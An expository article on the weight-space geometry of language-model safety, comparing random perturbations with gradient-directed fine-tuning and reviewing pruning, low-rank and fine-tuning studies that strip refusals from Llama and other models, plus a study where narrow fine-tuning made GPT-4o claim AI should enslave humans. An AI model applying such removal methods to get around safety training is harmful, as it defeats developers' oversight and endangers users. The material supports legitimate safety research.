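# Random and gradient-directed weight changes and the small subspace that carries a model's safety behavior

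## Background: weights, safety behavior and the argument in five premises

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for harmful help. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The same weights also encode its grammar, arithmetic and all its other abilities, so any later change to them could weaken the refusals. Some people change the weights for reasons unrelated to safety, such as rounding them to save memory or training the model further on a company's customer records. Others change them to remove the refusals.

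A geometric argument predicts that random and gradient-directed weight changes will affect safety behavior very differently. If refusal depends on only a few of the enormous number of directions in which the weights can move, a change unrelated to safety should barely move them in those directions, while an optimizer can move them there directly. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, call a version of this argument the prevailing explanation of why harmless training should not affect safety, and then dispute it.

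### Weights as a point in space

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds in this computation. Springer and colleagues experimented on models with about 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. The leading models had more than a trillion by September 2025, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

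A model with two weights can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one weight on each axis. A model with three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and a model with n weights is a point in n-dimensional space. This space is called weight space, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of all possible weight values. Lengths and angles work there as they do in two dimensions.

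A perturbation is any list of n numbers added to the weights, whatever the reason. Adding a perturbation Δθ to the original weights θ gives the altered model θ + Δθ. A perturbation has a length and a direction. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so adding 3 to one weight and 4 to another gives a length of 5. The direction is the proportion between the changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) vary the length while holding the direction fixed. They write the altered model as θ + αd, choose a direction d, and test the model at each step as they increase the multiplier α.

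The length of a weight change measures how far the weights moved, which can be a poor guide to how much the behavior changed. Han and colleagues give the example of swapping two neurons in one layer of a network and making the matching swap in the next layer. The network still computes exactly the same function, although its weights have moved a long way. The safety argument relies on a similar gap between distance and behavior, because it assumes that some directions in weight space affect behavior far more than others.

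A subspace is a flat slice through the origin of a space. In a room with the origin at one corner, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace, and the vertical line where two walls meet at that corner is a one-dimensional one. An arrow that runs from the corner 3 meters east, 4 meters north and 12 meters up is 13 meters long. Its projection onto the floor, the shadow it would cast under a light directly overhead, is 5 meters long, and the remaining vertical part is 12 meters long. In general, every vector splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it (University of Alberta, *Discover Linear Algebra*).

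The squares of the two lengths add up to the square of the arrow's length, 25 + 144 = 169, but the lengths themselves do not add up to 13. The literature therefore uses squared lengths. The floor receives 25/169, or about 15 percent, of this arrow's squared length, and this fraction is the arrow's projected share in the floor. The calculation is the same for a perturbation of a real model, with n dimensions in place of 3 and a k-dimensional subspace in place of the floor. A direction in weight space usually mixes many weights, raising some slightly and lowering others, so a ten-dimensional subspace is not a set of ten weights and may involve every weight in the model.

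### Gradients, fine-tuning and low-rank updates

One way to perturb a model's weights is to add random noise. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance for every weight, the perturbation is isotropic, meaning that no direction is more likely than any other.

Training instead derives its perturbations from an objective, a number that measures how well the model does on some examples. The gradient lists, for each of the n weights, how steeply the objective would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. It points in the direction in which the objective climbs fastest. According to Thinking Machines, a training pass computes all n slopes together with about three times the arithmetic of running the model. Testing the weights one by one would take billions of runs.

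Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe the standard form as starting from the existing weights and repeatedly following the gradient. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a perturbation: find the Δθ that minimizes

Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ),

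where the sum runs over the training examples and p is the probability that the altered model assigns to the desired answer. Safety appears nowhere in this expression. A company that fine-tunes on customer records and an attacker who fine-tunes on bomb recipes run the same procedure on different data, and either one ends up with a gradient-directed perturbation, the sum of many small steps along gradients.

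Many people fine-tune with low-rank updates, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores most of its weights in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Hu and colleagues leave the original matrix W unchanged and add to it a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The update's rank is at most the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, but a rank-1 update to it takes only 24,576 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium datasets.

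Rank and the k in the safety argument are different quantities. A rank-1 update can change every entry of a matrix. The sum of two rank-1 updates usually has rank 2, so the updates of a given low rank do not form a subspace. Fine-tuning can work with few adjustable numbers, which suggests that useful changes have a simple structure, but this does not establish how many directions control refusal.

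### What the experiments measure

Most experiments in this field equate safety behavior with refusal. *AlphaAlign* (2025), a paper on safety training, gives a typical formal definition, under which the model should refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones helpfully. Researchers who change weights focus on the harmful requests. They give the altered model a fixed list, often from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, and a judge decides whether each response counts as a safety failure.

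The most common summary is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as producing the unwanted behavior. The term "attack" comes from research on jailbreaking, where someone disguises a harmful prompt to get it past the model's training. In research on weight changes, most prompts are undisguised, and the attack is the change to the weights.

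The judge can be a crude list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", with the attack counted as successful if the response contains none of them. Peng and colleagues used such a list and found that four unaltered chat models failed on between 1 and 13 of the 520 AdvBench instructions (0.19 to 2.5 percent). Qi and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request and the response, and had it score harmfulness from 1 to 5. They report the average score over 330 harmful instructions and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that score 5. Springer and colleagues use the same scale with a different judge. Their unaltered Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 1.11, and it averaged above 4.5 after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples.

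Attack success rates depend partly on which judge scores the responses and what cutoff counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models for harmful output, of which 66 report attack success rates and 21 report harm scores. They ran eight judges from those papers on identical responses to one jailbreaking attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent across judges, and two of the judges disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. When a judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3 percent.

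Large effects depended much less on the judge. All eight judges scored a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model itself, at least 58 percentage points higher than the first. So a drop from near-total refusal to near-total compliance is believable under almost any judge, but a difference of two or three points between studies may come from the choice of judge alone.

Phrase lists count gibberish as a successful attack because it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. This matters especially for random perturbations, which can reduce a model to gibberish. Peng and colleagues found the opposite error in a Llama model without safety training, which repeated its system prompt and was scored as refusing.

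Even a perfect measure of refusal would not fully measure alignment, which is the broader match between what a system does and what its developers intend. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that most jailbreaking studies treat the two as the same and that researchers increasingly question this. The clearest evidence that a model can have one without the other is from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, including assertions that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Yet models with this training typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test of refusal alone. Models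 that the team fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned.

Refusal is an even poorer fit for models that act on their own, such as by sending emails or deleting files. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is all-or-nothing, whereas safe action needs a limit on scope. An assistant told to clear out one folder should delete those files and leave the rest of the disk alone, and a label of "refused" or "complied" doesn't show whether it did.

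In their mathematics, Springer and colleagues divide alignment into separate skills, such as refusal or medical accuracy, and give each its own sensitive directions. A value of k for refusal would then provide little evidence about the value for honesty.

### The five premises

With this vocabulary the argument can be put exactly.

1. Safety behavior depends on k directions in weight space, and k is far smaller than n. These directions span the safety subspace, for which several definitions compete.
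2. Accidental changes, meaning those not aimed at safety, are isotropic. This has to cover benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data with no intent to weaken safety, as well as rounding and noise.
3. An isotropic change puts only about k/n of its squared length into the safety subspace.
4. Optimization can put most of a change's length there.
5. The damage to safety behavior depends on the length that falls inside the safety subspace, and the rest of the change does next to nothing.

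The conclusion is that accidental loss of safety behavior is unlikely and deliberate loss is cheap.

In a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights and a safety subspace of 8,000 dimensions, k/n is one in a million. If damage grows with the square of the length inside the subspace, a perturbation that lies wholly inside it does as much harm as a random one a thousand times as long. "Cheap" refers primarily to the perturbation's length. The geometry doesn't directly show how much money or data an attack needs, although Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

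Only premise 3 is purely mathematical. It holds for any subspace chosen before the random change is drawn. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims, which no theorem could establish. Premise 1 is about how trained models store their safety behavior, and premise 2 is about what happens to the weights when people modify a model for other reasons.

The remaining two premises are partly mathematical and partly empirical. For premise 4, it is mathematically true that if an objective depends only on movement in k directions, its gradient lies entirely in the subspace they span. Experiments are needed to test whether the objectives attackers can write come close to meeting this condition.

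For premise 5, Springer and colleagues derive a formula that holds for small changes:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the model's output probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. The team computes it on examples of the safety behavior. If F is large along k directions and nearly zero along all others, only the part of Δθ within those k directions contributes to the damage, and doubling that part quadruples the damage. The derivation assumes that the starting model already behaves ideally on the examples. In the formula, "damage" means a fall in the probability of ideal responses, which differs from an attack success rate. Experiments on models are needed to determine how large a perturbation can get before the approximation fails, and how closely refusals follow the probabilities.

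If accidental changes favor some directions over others, the conclusion's reassurance about accidents loses its support, even if every other premise is true, but its warning about deliberate removal is unaffected. The warning would also hold if k were large, because an optimizer can follow a gradient through many directions about as easily as through a few. Only the reassurance needs a small k, because that is what makes a random change miss the subspace.

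## How much of a random change falls in a small subspace

Premise 3 is that an isotropic change puts about k/n of its squared length into the safety subspace. The proof takes only a few lines, and versions of the result appear in unrelated fields. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper on energy-minimizing maps, proves it as a lemma, and Springer and colleagues go through the same steps in an appendix.

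### From a random direction to the projected share

We can get a random direction by drawing a vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ) of n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of z is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), where |z| is the length of z. The density depends only on this length, so all directions are equally likely. Dividing z by its length gives g = z/|z|, a vector of length 1 in a uniformly random direction.

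The subspace may lie at any angle to the axes, which makes the projection of g awkward to compute. A rotation gets around this. Rotating g and the subspace together changes no lengths or angles, so it leaves the projected share as it was. Choose the rotation that carries the subspace onto the first k coordinate axes. The rotated g is still uniformly random, because all directions were equally likely before the rotation and remain so after it. (The subspace has to come first. Someone who had already seen z could pick a subspace that contains it.)

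Projecting onto the first k axes means keeping the first k entries and discarding the rest. The projected share is therefore

s = (z₁² + … + zₖ²) / (z₁² + … + zₙ²) = X / (X + Y),

where X is the sum of the first k squares and Y is the sum of the other n − k. A sum of k squared independent standard normal numbers follows the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. Y likewise follows the chi-square distribution with n − k degrees of freedom, and it is independent of X. A ratio built this way follows the Beta(k/2, (n−k)/2) distribution, whose density at s is proportional to

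s^(k/2 − 1) · (1 − s)^((n−k)/2 − 1).

We can find the average share without this formula. The n fractions z₁²/|z|², …, zₙ²/|z|² add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The share is the sum of k of these fractions, so it averages k/n.

In a room, where n = 3 and the floor has k = 2, a random arrow has, on average, two thirds of its squared length along the floor. Now suppose a model has 7 billion weights and a safety subspace of 100 dimensions, a number chosen only for illustration. The average share is then 100 in 7 billion, or about 1.4 in 100 million. Length scales with the square root of this share, so the part of a random perturbation that lies in the subspace is about 1/8,400 as long as the whole perturbation.

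The fraction of a random perturbation's length that falls in the subspace is the square root of the subspace's share of the dimensions, so the protection is weaker than the share suggests. If the subspace had a million dimensions instead of 100, its share would be only 1.4 in 10,000, but the part of the perturbation inside it would have 1/84 of the total length. A subspace with 1 percent of all the dimensions would contain a tenth of the length.

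### How far one draw can stray from the average

When k is large, single draws rarely give a share far above the average of k/n. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, a physics dissertation that uses the same distribution, gives the variance of the share as k(n−k)/(n²(n/2+1)). When k is much smaller than n, the standard deviation is about √(2/k) times the average. For k = 100, that is 14 percent of the average, and 19 draws in 20 give a share between about 1.1 and 1.9 in 100 million.

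With a single sensitive direction, the share varies much more relative to its average. It exceeds twice the average in about 16 percent of draws and falls below a tenth of the average in about a quarter. But twice the average is still only 2 in 7 billion, so this variation matters for safety only if a draw can ever place a large share of the total change in the subspace.

For one fixed direction, the natural measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between it and the perturbation. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and its square is the projected share for k = 1. In a random draw it is typically around 1/√n, or 1/84,000 in the running example. The chance that its absolute value exceeds t is at most

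2 exp(−nt²/2).

Ball, in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997), proves the main step geometrically. The unit vectors whose cosine with the fixed direction exceeds t form a cap on the sphere. The cap's fraction of the sphere's surface equals the fraction of the solid ball filled by the cone from the center to the cap. For t up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−t²). Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so the cone fills at most (1−t²)^(n/2) of the original ball, which is no more than exp(−nt²/2). The factor of 2 accounts for the cap on the opposite side.

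With 7 billion weights, the chance of a cosine above 1/10,000 is less than one in 790 trillion. The chance of a cosine above 1/1,000 is less than one in 10^1,519.

Whole subspaces obey a similar bound. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, needed one to show that a projection onto a random subspace can compress high-dimensional data while nearly preserving the distances between points. They prove that the share is at least β times its average, for any β above 1, with probability at most

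exp((k/2)(1 − β + ln β)).

For k = 100, the probability of a share at least twice the average is below one in 4 million. A share of 1 percent, which would put a tenth of the perturbation's length into the safety subspace, is 700,000 times the average, and the exponent in the bound on its probability is about −35 million.

Substituting β = sn/k gives the bound for any given share s, with exponent −sn/2 + (k/2)(1 + ln(sn/k)). The leading term is linear in n and does not depend on k, while the other term grows only logarithmically with n. The probability of a large overlap therefore falls exponentially as the number of weights grows, even when the subspace is a single line.

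### The expected damage from a random step

Springer and colleagues combine this geometry with the damage formula ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for one safety skill. Their theorem on "flat geometry" describes a random step of length η, written Δθ = ηg, that is short enough for the formula to hold. The expected damage is

η² Tr(F) / 2n,

plus an error that shrinks as η³.

The matrix F has n eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue, or curvature, that measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to movement in that direction. The trace of F, written Tr(F), is the sum of these curvatures. The damage from a step is half the sum of each curvature multiplied by the squared length of the step along its direction. A random step of length η has a squared length of η²/n along each direction on average, so its average damage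 is η² Tr(F)/(2n).

Suppose that each of the 100 safety directions in the running example has curvature λ and every other direction has none. The trace is then 100λ, and the expected damage from a random step is η²λ/140 million. A step of the same length along one safety direction does η²λ/2 of damage, 70 million times as much. A random step would have to be about 8,400 times as long to do the same expected damage.

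At that length the formula may no longer hold. The same difficulty arose a decade earlier in work on image classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length of the shortest change that alters an image's label with the length of random noise needed to alter it. For an image of n numbers, the noise had to be about √n times as long. If an adversary could search for the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions, that change had to be about √(n/m) times the minimum length, or 10 times when the subspace had 1 percent of the dimensions. Their proof for nonlinear classifiers requires the boundary between labels to be nearly flat, and for purely random noise the amount of bending it allows shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They found the estimates fit image networks of the time very accurately.

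In the other half of the theorem, Springer and colleagues prove that the projected share is usually close to k/n. It lies within a fraction ε of k/n with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cε²k), where c is an unspecified constant. They describe the chance of significant overlap as exponentially small in the dimension of the subspace. The guarantee weakens as k falls, which is awkward for a safety argument that relies on k being small.

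Dasgupta and Gupta's bounds are weaker for small k. For k = 8,000, they limit the chance that the share differs from k/n by more than 10 percent to about one in 100 million. For k = 100, the limits for the high and low sides add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing, and the share falls outside the 10 percent window about half the time. The reassurance still holds because it requires only that the share be small, which the bound on large overlaps ensures when n is much larger than k.

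A more serious gap concerns the directions outside the safety subspace. In their proof, Springer and colleagues bound the damage by

(η²/2) · (λ_max (1+ε) k/n + λ_next),

where λ_max is the largest curvature of all and λ_next is the largest curvature outside the subspace. They then drop λ_next as negligible. But the term beside it carries the factor k/n, so in the running example λ_next would have to be well below 1.4 hundred-millionths of λ_max before anyone could safely ignore it in this bound.

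Tiny curvatures outside the safety subspace can add up to most of the average damage from a random step. Suppose each of the 100 safety directions has a curvature of 1 and each of the other 7 billion directions has a curvature of one ten-millionth. The safety directions then contribute 100 to the trace and the rest contribute 700, so a random step does seven times as much expected damage outside the safety subspace as inside it. That step still does almost 9 million times less expected damage than a step of the same length along a sharp direction. Random changes therefore remain far safer than aimed ones, but k/n overstates how much safer. The paper's later condition for low-dimensional sensitivity limits the sum of all the remaining curvatures, which is the condition needed for random changes.

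The team offers the theorem as a null model and rejects it for real fine-tuning, whose updates take their direction from the training data.

### Fixed total length and fixed noise per weight

In high dimensions, only a small share of a random weight change typically falls in a small subspace. The damage also depends on the length of the whole change, and comparisons between models of different sizes depend heavily on what is held constant.

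If the total length η of a random change stays constant, having more weights does help protect the safety subspace. The change's projection onto that subspace has length about η√(k/n), where k is the subspace's dimension and n is the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights and the same k moves about a third as far within it. The flat-geometry theorem also fixes the total length, since it multiplies a vector of length 1 by η.

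Many experiments instead add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026), a paper on finding useful models among random perturbations of a trained one, uses σ = 0.002 in a small network. The squared length inside the subspace is then σ²X, where X is the chi-square variable from the derivation, with k degrees of freedom. Its average is σ²k, so the projected length is about σ√k regardless of n. *Wilkinson's bus* (2019), a paper on numerical errors in eigenvalue problems, gives both the chi-square distribution for a Gaussian vector, which depends only on k, and the Beta distribution for a vector of length 1, which also depends on n.

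The larger model is no better protected because the total perturbation grows with the number of weights. Noise of size σ on each of n weights has a total length of about σ√n. Multiplying that by √(k/n), the fraction that falls in a k-dimensional subspace, gives about σ√k, which doesn't depend on n. The table assumes a safety subspace of 100 dimensions in each model.

| Weights | Projected length, total length fixed at 100 | Total length, σ = 0.002 | Projected length, σ = 0.002 |
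|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 0.038 | 53 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion | 0.012 | 167 | 0.02 |
| 70 billion | 0.0038 | 529 | 0.02 |

Substituting η² = nσ² into the damage formula η²Tr(F)/2n also cancels n, leaving ½σ²Tr(F). A larger model therefore withstands noise of a given σ better only if its Tr(F) is smaller, which high-dimensional geometry doesn't imply.

Rounding acts like a random change rather than a gradient-directed one. When every weight is rounded to the nearest point on a grid, the grid spacing sets the typical error per weight, and adding more weights doesn't shrink it. Rounding errors aren't Gaussian, but the average of σ²k doesn't require them to be. If the errors have equal variance σ² and are uncorrelated, their variance along any direction v of length 1 is σ²(v₁² + … + vₙ²) = σ², and the variances along k perpendicular directions add up to kσ².

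The k/n result assumes that every weight receives noise of equal variance. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) distinguishes this absolute noise, with the same σ for every weight, from relative noise, which is scaled to each weight's size. Relative noise is not isotropic, since its variance along v is σ²(v₁²w₁² + … + vₙ²wₙ²), where w₁, …, wₙ are the weights. A subspace that mainly involves large weights therefore contains more than k/n of the squared length, and one that mainly involves small weights contains less. In the paper's experiments, the amount of relative noise a model could take before its loss rose by a set amount mostly fell as the model grew more complex. The pattern was less clear for absolute noise, which the paper attributes to weights changing in size during training. The same σ can therefore disturb one model much more than another.

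The ratio between aimed and random changes is the same under either way of fixing the size. An optimizer making a change of the same total length as the noise, σ√n, could put all of it inside the safety subspace, where the noise puts only σ√k. The ratio is therefore √(n/k), or 8,400 in the running example. But with σ fixed, a larger model is no safer from random changes, and the ratio rises only because an attacker matching the noise's total length can make a larger change within the subspace.

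### Many small random steps

Suppose a change to a model's weights is the sum of T independent random steps, each of length η. The squared length of the change is the sum of the steps' squared lengths plus cross terms between pairs of steps. The cross terms average zero because independent random steps are at right angles on average. The expected squared length is therefore Tη², and the weights end up about η√T from where they started. If all the steps pointed the same way, the distance would be ηT.

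A sum of isotropic steps also has no preferred direction, so its projected share follows the same Beta distribution as a single step's. After T steps of length η, the sum's length inside the safety subspace is about η√(Tk/n), or σ√(kT) if each step adds noise of size σ to every weight. With 100 safety directions among 7 billion, it takes about 70 million random steps to move the model as far inside the subspace as one step of the same length aimed directly into it. Under the quadratic formula, damage grows in proportion to T for random steps and to T² for steps in a constant direction.

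Evolution strategies, a way of training without gradients, are a practical example. At each step, the method makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each, and moves the weights by an average of the noise vectors, weighted by how well each copy scored. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) tracks how far the weights of a Llama model and a Qwen model moved under this method, with noise scale σ = 0.0015 and 30 noisy copies per step. If the movement were a pure random walk, the squared displacement of a weight matrix with p entries after T steps would be (σ/2)²Tp/30. The large weight matrices matched this prediction throughout the run.

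Some much smaller groups of weights, which rescale signals between layers, did not follow the √T law. They moved quickly at first and then stopped, as would happen if curvature confined the random walk. The √T law therefore describes movement with no restoring force.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the drift as a defect of the method, because weight changes irrelevant to the task keep accumulating even when training makes little progress in the useful direction. To fix this, it searches only a small space built from directions already known to improve performance.

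If every weight of a 7-billion-weight model followed the random-walk formula with the same settings, 100 steps would move the model a total distance of about 115. The distance moved within a 100-dimensional safety subspace would be about 0.014, and it would be the same in a model with 70 billion weights.

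## What a safety subspace is and whether models have one

Premise 1 is that real models have a safety subspace whose dimension k is far smaller than n, the number of weights. Researchers have looked for one using at least four definitions, which describe different objects. Depending on the definition, k could be anything from a handful to hundreds of millions.

### Four definitions

Springer and colleagues define the safety subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix F, computed on examples of a safety skill. These are the directions in which a small weight change alters the output probabilities most. The damage formula ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ uses the same matrix. Their formal condition requires every direction inside the subspace to have at least a certain curvature and limits the total curvature outside it.

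A subspace can also be derived from how alignment training changed the weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtract the model's weights before this training (the base model) from its weights afterward (the aligned model). They apply singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix of differences into rank-1 pieces and orders them by size. The directions of the largest pieces, called the leading singular vectors, span the candidate subspace. This method ranks directions by how far training moved the weights, which may be a poor guide to how strongly behavior responds to changes along them.

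Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, compute safety gradients, which are gradients of the model's loss on a harmful request paired with a refusal. The span of these gradients over many examples contains the directions in which a small step from the current weights changes how likely the model is to refuse. If the Fisher matrix comes from the same gradients, its leading eigenvectors lie within this span.

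Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, search for a sparse set of individual weights. A set of ten weights defines a ten-dimensional subspace aligned with the coordinate axes. The other definitions allow directions that mix millions of weights. A model could therefore have a one-dimensional safety subspace but no sparse set of safety weights.

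All four definitions concern weight space, but much of the best-known work on refusal concerns activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, activation space has 4,096 dimensions and weight space has about 7 billion, so a single refusal direction in activation space doesn't mean that k = 1 in weight space.

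### What "low rank" implies about k

Papers on safety subspaces often report a rank, which is easy to mistake for a dimension of weight space. Consider a 4096-by-4096 weight matrix, which turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs and has 16,777,216 entries. Suppose that safety depends on a fixed 41-dimensional space of outputs, or 1 percent of the ranks. A weight change affects only those outputs if every column of the change lies in the 41-dimensional space. Each column then has 41 free numbers. With 4,096 columns, the permitted changes form a subspace of

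41 × 4,096 = 167,936 dimensions.

The subspace has 1 percent of the matrix's dimensions, so on average it contains 1 percent of a random change's squared length. The part of the change that lies in the subspace is therefore about 10 percent as long as the whole change.

If every matrix in a 7-billion-weight model had such a subspace, k would be about 70 million, and an aimed change would move the model 10 times as far inside the safety subspace as a random change of the same length. If k were 100 for the whole model, the aimed change would move it 8,400 times as far. Safety could be called "low-rank" in both cases, but a random change would almost entirely miss the safety subspace only in the second.

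Fixing more of the structure gives much smaller subspaces. The table shows three meanings that "rank 41" could have for this matrix.

| What is fixed | Dimensions | Random change's squared length inside | Random change's length inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 output directions | 167,936 | 1% | 10% |
| 41 output and 41 input directions | 1,681 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 41 rank-1 patterns, with only their strengths free | 41 | 0.00024% | 0.16% |

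Springer and colleagues prove a bound that connects activations to weights and gives the largest of these counts. They assume that, on safety data, a layer's outputs and the error signals sent back through it lie in an r-dimensional space. For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, they show that the Fisher matrix estimated from those data has rank at most r·d. They call this low rank because r·d is far below d², the number of weights in the layer. For r = 41 and d = 4,096, the bound is again 167,936. Even with a single direction in the activations, the rank could be as high as 4,096 for each such layer. The true rank may be much lower, but evidence from activations alone can't establish that.

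### Removing weights and ranks from Llama 2

Much of the case for premise 1 comes from 2024 experiments by Wei and colleagues on two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They looked for the smallest part of the model they could remove to end refusals while leaving other abilities intact. They scored each weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The team selected weights with high safety scores, discarded any that also scored high on ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero.

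Zeroing fewer than 3 percent of the weights in the smaller model brought the attack success rate close to 100 percent. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original model. Preserving that accuracy required leaving the weights that mattered for ordinary instructions untouched. Zeroing the weights with the highest safety scores without this exclusion also eliminated refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35 percent.

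Wei and colleagues obtained a similar result with low-rank changes. In each matrix, they found the output directions most important for refusals, excluded the part that overlapped with the directions most important for ordinary instructions, and deleted the rest from the matrix. Changes of rank below 100, out of 4,096, were enough to disable refusal. In one run, they targeted only the top six safety directions in each matrix and protected the top 96 for ordinary instructions. The altered model failed to refuse 71 percent of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 58 percent.

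Even these small percentages leave k too large for the strong form of the argument. Three percent of 7 billion weights is 210 million dimensions, and a random change would have about 17 percent of its length there. Each successful removal in the experiments is also a single vector in weight space, so it proves that a damaging direction exists, but the geometric argument also needs the directions outside the region to be nearly harmless.

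Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. Training on 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94 percent with nothing frozen and to 89 percent with 67 percent of the weights frozen. Freezing the same weights helped more with only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53 to 23 percent. The team suggests that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, changing weights that don't support refusal in the finished model can also undo it.

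Two other teams have reported that freezing a safety region does preserve refusals. One froze whole layers, and the other froze rows and columns of weight matrices. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), who cite both results in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether methods of this kind find the same region when the harmful examples change. They ran several methods on ten datasets each and, for each method, divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in any of them, which gives 1 if the regions are identical.

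With the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues used, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across four models and various cutoffs. A related rule gave 0.55 to 0.72. Overlap fell sharply once the team removed weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. In Llama 2 7B, for example, it dropped from 0.29 to 0.18 for the top 1 percent of safety weights. For both scoring rules, datasets with more similar content tended to produce more similar regions.

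Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region independent of the dataset. This weakens the idea of one definite set of safety weights more than it weakens the claim that the set is small. Ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost none in common, so an overlap of 0.29 points to a shared core. That core can't exceed 1 percent of the weights, so with this overlap the ten regions together can't exceed about 3.4 percent.

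### Curvature and safety gradients

Sparse regions test premise 1 only indirectly, because the damage formula depends on curvature. The full Fisher matrix of a billion-weight model would have 10^18 entries, so Springer and colleagues treated each weight matrix separately. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labeled for safety, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell steeply in every layer.

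Some of this drop was inevitable, because a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions affect safety. The decline within the first 100 is more informative. If the gradients had been orthogonal and equally long, the plot would have shown 100 equal eigenvalues followed by zeros. The steep decline suggests that gradients from different examples share directions, although a few unusually long gradients could also cause it.

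The plot could miss a long tail of small curvatures, which would show up only with more examples and could account for most of the average damage from a random step. The plot also doesn't show that the sharp directions are specific to safety. Springer and colleagues note that a few large eigenvalues and many near zero are typical of neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues studied the safety gradients of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The gradient for each weight matrix is a matrix of the same size, and they calculated how much of its squared length lay in its 20 largest rank-1 components. The share was 86 percent in Llama 2, 92 percent in Llama 3.1, 94 percent in Mistral and 95 percent in Qwen 2.5.

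These figures describe the structure of a gradient, not the number of directions that affect safety. A gradient is a single vector in weight space, so it spans one dimension regardless of its rank as a matrix. Short texts also produce low-rank gradients whatever their subject, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-1 term per token (a word or word fragment), so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Gradients from equally short harmless exchanges would show how much of the concentration is related to safety.

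Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient over a larger set to find out whether different examples push the model in similar directions. For three general-purpose refusals, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the measure compares only output directions. If two gradients have the same output direction u but perpendicular input directions v and w, the matrices uvᵀ and uwᵀ score 1 even though they are at right angles in weight space. The high scores are therefore compatible with a subspace of 167,936 dimensions or a much smaller one.

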